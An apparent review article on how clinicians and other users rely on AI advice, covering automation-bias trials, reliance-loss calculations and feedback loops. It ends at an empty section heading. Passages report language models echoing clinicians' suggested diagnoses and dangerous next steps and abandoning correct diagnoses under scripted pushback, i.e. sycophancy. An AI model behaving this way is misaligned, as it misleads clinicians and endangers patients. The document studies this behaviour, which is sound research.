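In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians practising in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Between June and August 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use their usual medical resources and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o.

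The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive the chatbot's unmodified recommendations. The other 22 received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians then scored the answers without knowing which group each came from.

*Trust or Verify* (Akhtar et al., 2025), the trial's registration, describes the scoring. Physicians named up to three possible diagnoses, listed findings for and against each, chose the most likely diagnosis, and proposed up to three next steps. They could earn points for every part, so a physician who chose the wrong diagnosis could still get a decent score by listing the right one and proposing sensible tests.

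| Measure | Unmodified advice | Errors in three cases | Raw difference | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points |
| Score for the likeliest diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points |

In the preprint, the 95% confidence interval for the 14-point difference runs from 8.3 to 19.7.

The raw difference is one group's average minus the other's. The adjusted difference comes from a regression, a statistical model that estimates what the gap would have been if the two groups had been alike in other respects that affect scores. Even with random assignment, one group in a small trial can easily end up with more of the experienced doctors. Suppose the physicians who received flawed advice would have scored 2.4 points higher than the others if everyone had received the same advice. The flawed advice would then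 have lowered their average score by 14.0 points, but the raw gap would be only 11.6. The choice of adjustments can change the result, so it is reassuring that the raw gap is also large.

Both figures are averages over all six cases, but the advice was wrong in only three. If the errors affected only those three cases, they lowered scores there by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the rest were unaffected, the loss among those who consulted it was about 40 points per flawed case. These estimates are rough because a physician who noticed one error might have started to doubt the correct advice too.

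Wrong advice still had a large effect on physicians who had completed 20 hours of such training and were free to ignore the chatbot. Because every participant had received the training, the trial does not show whether it helped. Physicians without it might have done just as badly or much worse.

### Whether a colleague would have had the same effect

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object to calling this effect automation bias. They think the trial shows the ordinary effect of wrong information, and that wrong advice from a human colleague would have misled physicians too. They also argue that teaching physicians to be uniformly sceptical of AI is the wrong remedy.

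The first point matters because Akhtar and colleagues planned, in their registration, to treat a larger gap between the groups as a sign of stronger automation bias. But any two groups that paid attention to their advice would show a gap if one group's advice was worse. Even a physician who gave the chatbot the right amount of weight would sometimes accept a wrong answer, because it makes sense to listen to an adviser that is usually right.

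In the flight simulator, Skitka's students knew that the gauges were always right, so they had no good reason to follow an instruction that a gauge contradicted. Physicians, by contrast, rarely have an infallible source to check a recommendation against. Symptoms fit several diseases, and a confident recommendation is some evidence about which one the patient has. To show that the physicians relied on the chatbot too much, a researcher would have to establish that the evidence in the case should have outweighed the recommendation, or that the physicians would have questioned the same recommendation from someone else.

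A physician who discounts every AI recommendation equally will avoid some wrong ones but lose the benefit of many right ones. Helping physicians tell which recommendations to doubt is more useful. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested this approach by showing physicians an accuracy rating beside each recommendation.

A chatbot's errors are no less dangerous if it is only as persuasive as a colleague. A colleague's mistake usually affects only the patients of a few doctors, while thousands of doctors may receive the same mistake from one model. A second opinion may offer little protection if it comes from someone who consulted the same model.

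### A trial with four groups

Researchers could settle the dispute about the name by randomly assigning physicians to four groups. The first would work without advice, the second would receive correct advice from an AI, and the third would receive wrong advice from the AI. The fourth would receive the same wrong advice, word for word, but would be told it came from a colleague.

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
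|---|---|
| Correct AI advice and no advice | The benefit of good advice |
| Wrong AI advice and no advice | The harm of bad advice, compared with working alone |
| Wrong AI advice and correct AI advice | That benefit and that harm added together |
| Wrong AI advice and the same advice from a colleague | The additional harm, if any, because the advice came from an AI |

The control group in Qazi and colleagues' trial received correct AI advice, so the trial cannot show whether the physicians would have done better without a chatbot. Suppose that physicians scored 85 on a case with correct advice and 57 with wrong advice, in line with the estimated difference of 28 points. If they would have scored 80 alone, correct advice raised their score by 5 points and wrong advice lowered it by 23. If they would have scored 60 alone, correct advice raised it by 25 and wrong advice lowered it by 3. The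 trial's results would be the same in both situations, but a hospital would have much more reason to use the chatbot in the second.

Wrong AI advice can be worse than no advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues with hospital clinicians in 13 US states. When the clinicians saw predictions from a systematically biased AI model, their accuracy fell to 61.7%, below their unaided baseline. This is direct evidence of harm, but it doesn't show whether equally biased predictions from a colleague would have done as much harm.

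In the four-group trial, both groups with wrong advice should get correct advice on most of their cases, because physicians would soon stop listening if all the advice were wrong. The researchers should then compare scores on the cases with planted errors. They should also tell all the physicians the same thing about how often the adviser is right. Otherwise, physicians might follow the AI more often simply because they thought it more accurate than the colleague, which could be a reasonable belief.

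The cases with correct advice would then help distinguish two explanations. If physicians accepted the AI's advice more often than the colleague's whether the advice was right or wrong, they would be giving the AI more weight in general. If they did so only when the advice was wrong, they would be worse at detecting the AI's errors, perhaps because they expected a machine to make different ones.

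Changing only the adviser's name tests the effect of the name, not the effect of other differences between chatbots and colleagues, such as a chatbot's fluent prose or a colleague's ability to mention that the case is outside their field. Testing those differences would require a version of the study in which real colleagues gave the advice in their own way.

Such a trial would also have to be much larger. Akhtar and colleagues planned for 25 physicians in each group, which they calculated would be enough to detect a difference of 8 points. The difference between an AI and a colleague might well be smaller. Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of participants needed, so detecting 4 points would take about 100 physicians in each group, or 400 in all.

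### Physicians who saw the outcomes

In these experiments, people judged the advice before they knew how the case turned out. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians stop trusting a bad system once they can watch it fail, in two experiments with 223 physicians recruited online.

The physicians imagined treating a fictitious disease with a drug still under development. They saw 60 patients one at a time. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. For each patient, the physicians decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. At the end, they rated how well the drug worked in each group, from 0 to 100.

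| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |
| Average rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating for "less sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |

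In the first experiment, the labels caused physicians to withhold a useful drug. The average physician left about 13 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients untreated, including between six and seven who would have recovered only with the drug. Among the "highly sensitive" patients, the average physician left fewer than two such patients untreated. In the second experiment, the drug was useless, but the physicians thought it worked in both groups, and better in patients with the favourable label.

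The evidence against the labels was weaker than it looks from these percentages. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. With so few patients, chance alone would typically make the two recovery rates differ by around 14 percentage points. A physician who trusted the labels at the start could reasonably have kept believing in a modest difference between them.

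The ratings in the second experiment are harder to defend. The average physician treated about 11 "less sensitive" patients and left 19 untreated, and the two sets recovered at about the same rate. A rating of 47 for the drug is far above what those outcomes suggest. But the AI did not necessarily cause this mistake. People often credit a useless treatment when many patients recover anyway, and no group of physicians saw the same patients without labels.

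Vinas and colleagues consider whether the physicians were being sensible. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, the instructions did not mention that the classification was untested, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. The researchers argue that at least the final ratings should have reflected the recoveries.

The experiments also give some support to Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu. The researchers who ran them had previously given the same task to members of the public, without explicitly saying that the classification came from AI, and found the same pattern. In the first experiment with physicians, neither their attitudes toward AI nor their rating of this AI's reliability had a detectable effect on how far they followed the labels. Both results suggest that people may defer to a classification regardless of its source. However,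 they cannot replace the comparison with a colleague, because the two samples of participants differed in more than the description they received.

### Rejecting good advice

A fair test of whether people accept wrong recommendations also has to count how often they reject correct ones. Otherwise, someone who rejected every recommendation would get a perfect score. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports a pilot study in which most participants were nurses. Participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations, even though they reported trusting them less than the correct ones, and rejected about one in six of the correct ones.

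In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians gave more wrong final diagnoses after rejecting an AI's advice than after accepting it. They diagnosed images of the ear, saw the AI's diagnosis and then gave a final one. The AI disagreed with their first diagnosis in 499 of 1,300 assessments. Clinicians accepted its diagnosis in 395 of these, and 16 of their final diagnoses were wrong. They rejected it in the other 104, and 71 of their final diagnoses were wrong. Some of those 71 were probably rejections of correct advice, though the AI could also have been wrong in some cases.

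After seeing the AI's diagnosis, clinicians corrected 384 of their initial errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. In 33 of those 46 cases, the AI had agreed with the clinician's correct first answer, so at most 13 of the changes could have come from following wrong advice. Counting all 46 as automation bias would overstate it at least threefold.

Experts seem especially likely to reject advice. Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies on the topic have found *algorithm aversion*, a tendency to distrust and override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate. It also reports that the effect is strongest among highly trained experts. In the ear study, when doctors disagreed with the AI, professors accepted its diagnosis 66% of the time, senior residents 84% and junior residents 80%. People with better judgement can reasonably reject more advice,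 but the professors were right in only 11 of the 26 cases in which they rejected the AI's diagnosis, so at least some of their confidence was probably misplaced.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, notes that in some of them clinicians' trust fell sharply after they saw an AI make an error, even when it was performing as well as expected. This seems to conflict with the results of Vinas and colleagues, in which physicians kept following useless labels. The difference may be that a clinician can recognise a plainly wrong diagnosis at once, whereas no single patient's recovery could show that the labels were meaningless.

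The same people can both accept wrong advice and reject correct advice, and a change in the AI can affect one mistake more than the other. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compared physicians' responses to an agentic AI, which used tools in ways they could verify, and to a version without those abilities. The physicians trusted wrong answers 49 times with the agentic system and 67 times with the other version. They distrusted correct answers 5 times with the agentic system and 37 times with the other version.

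## Calculating how much is lost through poor reliance

People who accept some wrong advice and reject some correct advice may be following the AI too often or too rarely, or they may be following it at a suitable rate but in the wrong cases. These problems call for different remedies, but a count of accepted errors does not distinguish between them. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides a way to calculate the loss from each.

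### What counts as over-reliance

Researchers usually judge reliance one case at a time. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines over-reliance as switching from a right first answer to the AI's wrong one, and under-reliance as keeping a wrong first answer when the AI's was right. If the person's first answer matched the AI's, the case counts as neither, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI.

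This scheme judges people by how each case turned out, which they could not know at the time. Suppose an AI is right in 90% of disagreements of a certain kind, and people cannot tell which 10% it gets wrong. The best policy is to follow it every time, but the scheme would then count one case in ten as over-reliance.

Guo and colleagues instead evaluate the person's policy by its *reliance level*, the share of disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer. They compare this with the level of an ideal decision-maker, who knows how often the AI is right in each recognisable kind of case and always chooses the answer more likely to be right. *Over-reliance* means following the AI more often than this ideal, and *under-reliance* means following it less often. By this definition, someone with automation bias may not be over-relying if the advice they fail to check is right often enough.

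Neither definition is standard. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of recent experiments, found three common ways of conceptualising reliance, so rates of over-reliance from different papers may not measure the same thing.

### The two losses

For each case, the calculation requires the correct answer, the person's own answer, the AI's answer and the final decision. It also requires a score for each outcome. The simplest score is one point per correct decision, but a hospital could deduct more points for a missed cancer than for a false alarm.

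| Quantity | Symbol | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance level | γ | Share of disagreements in which the final decision is the AI's answer |
| Baseline | R₀ | Expected score from always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is better |
| Benchmark | R | Expected score from making the best choice in each case, given what is known at the time |
| Best score at the observed reliance level | Rₘ | Expected score of an ideal decision-maker who has to follow the AI exactly as often as the person did |
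| Actual score | B | What the person achieved |

To find Rₘ, one ranks the cases by how much better the AI's answer is expected to be than the person's. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI in the cases at the top of the list until reaching the observed level, and follows the person in the rest. The two losses are then:

reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) ÷ (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) ÷ (R − R₀)

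Reliance loss is the amount lost by following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss is the amount lost by following it in the wrong cases. Both are expressed as fractions of R − R₀, the most that choosing case by case can add to the score of a fixed policy. If they add up to more than 1, the person would have scored higher by following the same side, either the AI or their own judgment, in every case. Cases in which the person and the AI agree add the same amount to every score, so they don't affect the difference between scores.

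### A worked example

Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree about whether each of 100 scans shows a tumour, so exactly one of them is right each time. The AI is right on 90% of the 60 sharp scans and 25% of the 40 blurred ones. The doctor follows the AI on a random 30 of the sharp scans and a random 20 of the blurred ones.

| Policy | Correct on sharp scans | Correct on blurred scans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
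| Always follow the doctor | 6 | 30 | 36 |
| Always follow the AI | 54 | 10 | 64 |
| Follow the AI on all sharp scans only | 54 | 30 | 84 |
| Follow the AI on 50 sharp scans only | 46 | 30 | 76 |
| What the doctor did | 30 | 20 | 50 |

The baseline is 64 and the benchmark is 84, so the range is 20. The doctor's reliance level is 50%, below the ideal of 60%, so the doctor under-relies on the AI. An ideal decision-maker limited to following the AI 50 times would get 76 scans right. The reliance loss is (84 − 76) ÷ 20 = 0.4, and the discrimination loss is (76 − 50) ÷ 20 = 1.3. The total loss of 1.7 is above 1 because the doctor got 50 scans right, 14 fewer than the AI would have alone.

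When each case is judged separately, the same doctor accepted 18 wrong answers and rejected 32 correct ones. But the ideal decision-maker would still have accepted 6 wrong answers and rejected 10 correct ones, so 16 of the 50 errors were unavoidable with the information available.

Persuading the doctor to follow the AI 60 times would produce 8 more correct answers only if the doctor chose the right scans. If the doctor kept choosing at random, following the AI on 36 sharp scans and 24 blurred ones, the expected total would rise only from 50 to 52.8. A doctor who cannot tell the two kinds apart should follow the AI every time and get 64. This is over-reliance by the definition above, with a reliance loss of 1, but it gives more correct answers than the doctor got. The ideal level of reliance is therefore a sensible target only for people who can also tell which cases to follow the AI on.

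### What each loss suggests about design

When the reliance loss is high, it may help to change how often people follow the AI, for instance by telling them its overall accuracy or giving them feedback on past decisions. If the discrimination loss is high, they may need help recognizing when to follow it. The software could flag blurred scans or display the AI's record on similar ones. It could also send sharp scans to the AI and blurred ones to the doctor, which would reach 84 without asking the doctor to judge the advice. Guo and colleagues caution that in practice a change aimed at one loss will probably affect the other.

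Calculating the losses separately also helps researchers avoid mistaking following the AI more often for better judgement. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right in 75% of trials, and participants who overrode it were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. Anything that made them follow it more would have raised their scores, even if they were no better at spotting its mistakes. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* warns that researchers often conflate how people rely on an AI with how good their decisions are.

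Neither loss shows that the interface is to blame. The doctor's discrimination loss would be 1.3 whether the screen shrank the scans until the blur was invisible, the doctor was exhausted, or nobody had mentioned that the AI does badly on blurred scans. A reliance loss could come from a misleading display or from a hospital rule that makes doctors justify every departure from the AI's advice.

Blaming the doctor would be just as hasty, because the benchmark assumes someone who knows the figures of 90% and 25%. The blog post *minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making* (2024) argues that researchers can attribute a loss to human bias only if their experiment gave participants the information needed to find the best decision. The calculation shows what kind of mistake people are making, but to find out why, an investigator still has to change the display, the training or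 the rules one at a time.

### Three experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments. They plotted the losses on charts and described their relative sizes in the text.

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. Participants were right 51.1% of the time without help and 61.9% when they saw the AI's verdict. They were right 72.5% of the time when the words that mattered most to the verdict were also highlighted, and 74.6% when they were told the AI's accuracy instead. The AI alone was right 87% of the time.

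In the reanalysis, the AI alone beat the participants in every condition, and the benchmark was only marginally higher than the AI's score. Someone with perfect judgement would have gained almost nothing from the participants' own opinions. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to testing whether people and AI can do better together. The narrow range also makes the losses hard to interpret, since dividing by a small number inflates them. If the range in the worked example were 2 scans, a shortfall of 8 scans would be a loss of 4.

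The shaded words and the stated accuracy led to similar reliance losses, but the discrimination loss was smaller with the stated accuracy. Guo and colleagues suggest that the stated accuracy helped people work out when the AI was more likely to be right than they were. This explanation is doubtful, because a single overall figure doesn't show which verdicts are wrong. In Lai and Tan's own analysis, participants who saw the figure followed correct verdicts significantly more often than wrong ones, but so did participants who saw words shaded at random.

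Lai and Tan also found it easy to make people follow an AI more without giving them a good reason. Random shading had this effect, and so did falsely stating that the AI was only 50% accurate, compared with saying nothing about its accuracy. Adding that this meant "5 out of 10 times" removed most of the statement's effect. A designer who measured only reliance could have counted the random shading as a success, since more reliance improved accuracy in this task.

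The second experiment, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), used an AI about as accurate as the participants. Participants answered 20 multiple-choice questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 65% of them, and people in a pilot study were right on 67%. Participants who saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence did 20.1% better, in relative terms, than those without AI, and also did better than the AI alone. Adding explanations of the AI's answers did not significantly improve results further. The explanations seemed to help when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong, so the experimenters worried that they increased blind trust.

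The reanalysis confirmed that participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this caused very little loss. Nearly all the loss was discrimination loss. Telling people to trust the AI less would therefore have been a poor remedy. Guo and colleagues recommend explanations that help users recognise the questions on which the AI is likely to fail.

The size of that discrimination loss is less certain than the finding that it was the main source of loss. To calculate the benchmark, Guo and colleagues treated the data from the experiment as a complete description of the task. With only 20 questions, the ideal decision-maker would in effect know which ones the AI had got wrong, which no participant could know. In the worked example, treating each scan as its own category would similarly raise the benchmark from 84 to 100 and count the 16 unavoidable errors as losses. When Guo and colleagues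 repeated the calculation with similar cases grouped together, the benchmark was lower, but discrimination was still the main source of loss.

In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, 531 members of the public predicted whether criminal offenders would be rearrested. Some saw an algorithm's prediction from the start, while others saw it only after making their own prediction, which they could then revise. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. In the reanalysis, those who answered first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have brought people closer to the right rate of following the algorithm without helping them choose the right cases in which to follow it.

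### Why the person's own answer is hard to obtain

Without the person's own answer, nobody can tell whether the person and the AI disagreed. But the rearrest experiment suggests that asking for that answer changes what is being measured. A hospital that tests its doctors by having them commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's suggestion may find a smaller reliance loss than it has on the wards, where the suggestion is already on the screen when the doctor opens the case.

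Taking the unaided answers from other people avoids this but introduces guesswork. In the hotel and law school experiments, nobody answered the same question both with and without the AI, so the reanalysis treated each participant's unaided answer as a draw from the answers that people gave to that question without the AI. If most people choose B without the AI, and a participant chooses B after the AI shows it, the calculation cannot establish whether that participant would have chosen B anyway.

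The method also assumes that the final decision is either the person's answer or the AI's. Even the law school questions do not quite fit this assumption, because they had four options and a participant could settle on an answer that differed from both. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that experiments on reliance typically have people accept or reject an AI's output, in whole or in part. The assumption fits conversations much worse, since a patient who discusses a headache with a chatbot may take one fact from it, ignore another and ask about a third, and may have had no answer in mind at the start.

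Some researchers use questionnaires instead. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of conversational support for industrial tasks, measured participants' stated willingness to rely on the system in later decisions. Stated willingness is easy to collect but can be a poor predictor of behaviour, as it was for the pilots in the simulated engine fire.

### Extensions from 2025 and 2026

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, separate the same two problems with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise. They need only two rates. The *hit rate* (H) is how often people adopt the AI's answer when it contradicts theirs and is right, and the *false alarm rate* (F) is how often they adopt it when it contradicts theirs and is wrong. If z(p) converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve, then:

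discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

response bias: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A d′ of 0 means people cannot tell good advice from bad, and a positive c means they tend to reject advice, good or bad. The doctor in the worked example adopted 32 of 64 correct answers and 18 of 36 wrong ones. Both rates are 50%, so d′ and c are both 0. This agrees with the finding that the doctor chose badly. A neutral bias (c = 0) can still be a mistake when the AI is right in most disagreements.

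Across ten datasets, including some from each of the three experiments that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, people adopted the AI's answer in 34% of the disagreements in which it was right and 20% of those in which it was wrong. These averages give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63. People followed the AI in roughly 29% of disagreements, although it was right in about 62%. They were therefore poor at telling when the AI was right and, unlike the participants who answered the law school questions, reluctant to change their minds. Whether people rely too much or too little evidently depends on the task.

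Berger and colleagues also tested an arrangement in which nobody has to judge the AI's advice. A person and the AI answer independently, and if they disagree, a second person decides. Berger and colleagues calculated from the same data that, in all ten sets, this would have been 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points more accurate than giving people advice. It needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. On the cases that the AI got wrong, it was about 12 points less accurate than ordinary advice, because the second person often made the same mistake. The arrangement is more accurate on average because the AI is usually right, so it would be a bad choice where the AI's rare errors are the most serious.

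Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, remove the restriction to two answers. They calculate how much a source of information could add to decisions that people or an AI already make:

added value = R(decisions and new information) − R(decisions alone)

Here R is the best expected score that anyone could achieve using the information in the brackets. The decisions can be numbers, such as house prices, or free text. In one demonstration, Guo and colleagues compared radiologists' written reports on chest X-rays with the predictions of five AI models, using blood tests as the standard. For every model, the predictions and the reports each contained useful information that the other lacked.

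They also examined judgements about whether videos were deepfakes. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the useful information available, while the judgements people made without the AI contained about 15%. The judgements people made after seeing the AI's predictions contained only about 30%, which means they left much of the information in those predictions unused.

Guo and colleagues tested whether the measure predicts which AI will help people most. They had 421 people estimate house prices before and after seeing an AI's estimate. Two models were about equally accurate, but one used two features that participants saw only under meaningless labels. That model reduced participants' average error by 6.24 percentage points, compared with 5.96 for the other. The difference is in the predicted direction but very small, even though the experiment was designed to give one model an advantage.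 Highlighting the features through which that model added to people's own judgement increased the reduction to 6.94 points.

Researchers could apply this approach to chatbot conversations that lead to a decision they can score, such as whether to go to hospital. They would also need a reliable record of which decision was right and enough similar conversations to estimate the best achievable score.

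## Testing for errors that build up over repeated use

The calculation of reliance losses treats every case as separate, and so do most tests of AI models. Each question starts a new conversation with a user who has no history, and the score is an average over questions. Such tests cannot detect an error that starts small and grows as the person and the model respond to each other. Ding and Tan (2026), in *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Interaction*, argue that averages hide behaviour that appears only over several turns, though they offer only a constructed example and no data. Experiments on people often have the same limit. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) reports changes in belief after people read ready-made AI answers, but does not establish whether repeated exposure would add to them.

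Errors can build up in at least three ways. The model may repeat the user's mistake, and the user may take this as confirmation. A small bias may grow as it passes back and forth between the user and the model. The user may also gradually lose the skill needed to catch the model's errors.

### When the model repeats the user's mistake

Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 60% chance that a patient has pneumonia. An independent adviser would name pneumonia for 80% of patients who have it and 20% of those who don't. If this adviser names it, the doctor's estimate should rise to 86%, and if a second, equally good independent adviser does too, it should rise to 96%. But if a chatbot lists pneumonia only because the doctor mentioned it, it would have done so whether or not the patient had it, so its answer isn't evidence and the estimate should stay at 60%. A doctor who mistakes the repetition for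 an independent opinion will become much more confident without any new evidence.

In *echoing*, the model presents something from the user's message as the result of its own analysis. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) measured echoing with 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The researchers tested eight models at various reasoning settings, 21 versions in all, and ran each version 20 times per case under three conditions. In the first, the model received only the case. In the second, it also received an expert's list of possible diagnoses, which included the right one, and a list of sensible next steps. In the third, the researchers deleted the right diagnosis and replaced the next steps with ones that an inexperienced doctor might plausibly suggest, some of them dangerous. They instructed the model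 to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

The models drew on the clinician's lists anyway. The median version shared at least three diagnoses with the clinician in 65.8% of runs before seeing the lists and in 93.5% afterwards. For next steps, the figure rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. Only the increases are evidence of echoing, because a model will often agree with a clinician whose lists it hasn't seen.

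The expert's input raised the share of runs in which the model listed the right diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points, though some of this gain was copying from a list that contained the answer. The misleading input lowered the share by an average of 5.4 points, but by 29.8 points for GPT-4o and hardly at all for Gemini 3 Pro. Of the suggested steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal, GPT-4o repeated 78% in at least one of its 20 runs, while Gemini 3 Pro, at its high reasoning setting, repeated 11%. There were apparently only 27 such steps, and developers have since released newer models, so the ranking matters less than the size of the differences.

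*Sycophancy*, the usual term for the flattery discussed earlier, means agreeing with users to please them. Users can notice when a model agrees with them and take that into account, but they can't easily tell when an item in a list of diagnoses came from their own message.

Lopez and colleagues tested open disagreement separately by sending the model scripted arguments for a different diagnosis. GPT-4o always switched to the right diagnosis when it had been wrong, but it also switched to a plausible wrong one 97% of the time when it had been right. GPT-5's reasoning versions switched to the wrong diagnosis only 6% to 7% of the time, but they switched to the right one only about 27% of the time. Testing with only wrong arguments would have made GPT-5 look far better than GPT-4o without showing that it usually failed to accept corrections.

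Lopez and colleagues tested only the model's half of the process and did not measure whether clinicians grew more confident when they saw their own ideas in the model's answer. Batista and Griffiths studied the person's half in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026). They asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4 and 6. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but a natural first guess is narrower, such as "increases by two". In each of three rounds, participants saw an example, stated their guess and rated how likely it was to be right. A chatbot based on GPT-5.1 supplied every example after the first.

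| Instructions to the chatbot | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Give random even numbers, whatever the guess | 29.5% |
| Give examples that contradict the guess | 14.1% |
| Praise the participant's thinking | 11.8% |
| Give examples that fit the guess | 8.4% |
| No instructions about examples or praise | 5.9% |

The numbers 8, 10 and 12 fit both "increases by two" and the real rule, so they cannot help anyone choose between the two rules. People who used the chatbot without special instructions did about as badly as those whose chatbot was instructed to confirm their guesses, and their confidence rose by a similar amount. The confidence result is less certain, because 16% of the participants with random examples gave no final rating, compared with 2% of those with confirming examples.

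Batista and Griffiths call the chatbot's ordinary behaviour sycophantic, but its choice of examples probably mattered more than flattery, because participants whose chatbot praised them did no worse than those with the ordinary one. The researchers also show mathematically that a perfectly rational person would become surer of a wrong guess in this way if the person believed the chatbot chose its examples without regard to the guess. In another experiment, described in *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices used either a highly sycophantic chatbot or a less sycophantic one to solve problems. The less sycophantic one turned more of their wrong beliefs into neutral or correct ones.

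To test whether a product echoes its users' opinions, researchers can run each case without the user's opinion, with a correct opinion and with a wrong one, then count the statements the model makes only when given an opinion. They should then show the answers to users and record their confidence before and after. For comparison, some users should see an answer that the model produced without their opinion. If a diagnosis raises users' confidence as much when the model repeated it from them as when the model reached it independently, users are treating the repetition as evidence.

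### When a small bias passes back and forth

An AI system can return a person's mistake at roughly its original size, but it can also amplify a bias. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad. The researchers trained a small neural network on the answers of 50 people, then had 50 new people do the task with the network.

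| Who judged | Share judged "more sad" |
|---|---|
| First group of people | 53.1% |
| Network trained on their answers | 65.3% |
| New people, before using the network | 49.9% |
| New people, average while using it | 56.3% |
| New people, in the last block of trials | 61.4% |

The new participants had learned to see the faces as sadder. These figures do not come from copying, because the participants gave their own answer to each set before they saw the network's. When Glickman and Sharot replaced the network with people, the last group's answers did not change detectably (50.6% before and 51.5% during the interaction). In a separate task with moving dots, an accurate algorithm made people more accurate.

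The network exaggerated the bias because the answers it learned from were inconsistent. If a network can't predict from the faces which answer people will give, its best guess is the more common answer. In an extreme version, the researchers trained it on random answers of which 53% were "more sad", and it classified every set as "more sad". When they trained it on accurate answers with the same small bias, it reproduced the bias without enlarging it.

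Different people took part at each stage and the researchers trained the network only once, so nobody went through the loop twice. A chatbot also does not retrain during a conversation, but it can still take on the user's bias because each reply depends on the earlier messages and any notes the software saved from past sessions.

### When a loop settles and when it grows

A little arithmetic shows why the number of exchanges matters. Suppose a user starts with an error of s points on some scale. The model's answers move by a times any new shift in the user's view, and the user's view then moves by b times the shift in the answers. One round trip multiplies the shift by r = a × b, so the user's total error is a geometric series:

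s + sr + sr² + sr³ + … = s ÷ (1 − r), if r is less than 1

If r is 1 or more, the sum has no limit. The table gives the total for a starting error of 2 points and a user who takes on half of the model's shift (b = 0.5).

| a | r | After 1 round trip | After 5 | After 10 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 3.5 | 6.6 | 7.7 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 12 | 22 | No limit |
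| 2.4 | 1.2 | 4.4 | 19.9 | 64.3 | No limit |

A test that stopped before the first round trip would find a 2-point error in every row. If both sides pass on less error than they receive, the error levels off, so it can grow without limit only if at least one side amplifies it. In practice, errors eventually stop growing because they reach the end of the scale or the user sees evidence from another source.

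In the experiment with faces, a bias of 3.1 points in the first group led to an average shift of 6.4 points in the last, which makes r about 2. This is weak evidence that a real loop would keep growing. The 95% confidence interval for the first group's bias runs from about 1 to 6 points, so r could be anywhere from about 1 to 6 even if the 6.4 were exact. r would also fall as the bias grew. The network multiplied the first group's bias by five, and it could not have multiplied the result by five again without classifying more than 100% of the sets as sad.

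Researchers can measure a by sending a model messages that contain errors of known sizes, and b by showing people answers shifted by known amounts. They should then have the same people use the same model for many rounds and check whether the total error matches the prediction. Participants should give their own answer before seeing each reply, as they did in Glickman and Sharot's experiment.

### Chatbots and delusional beliefs

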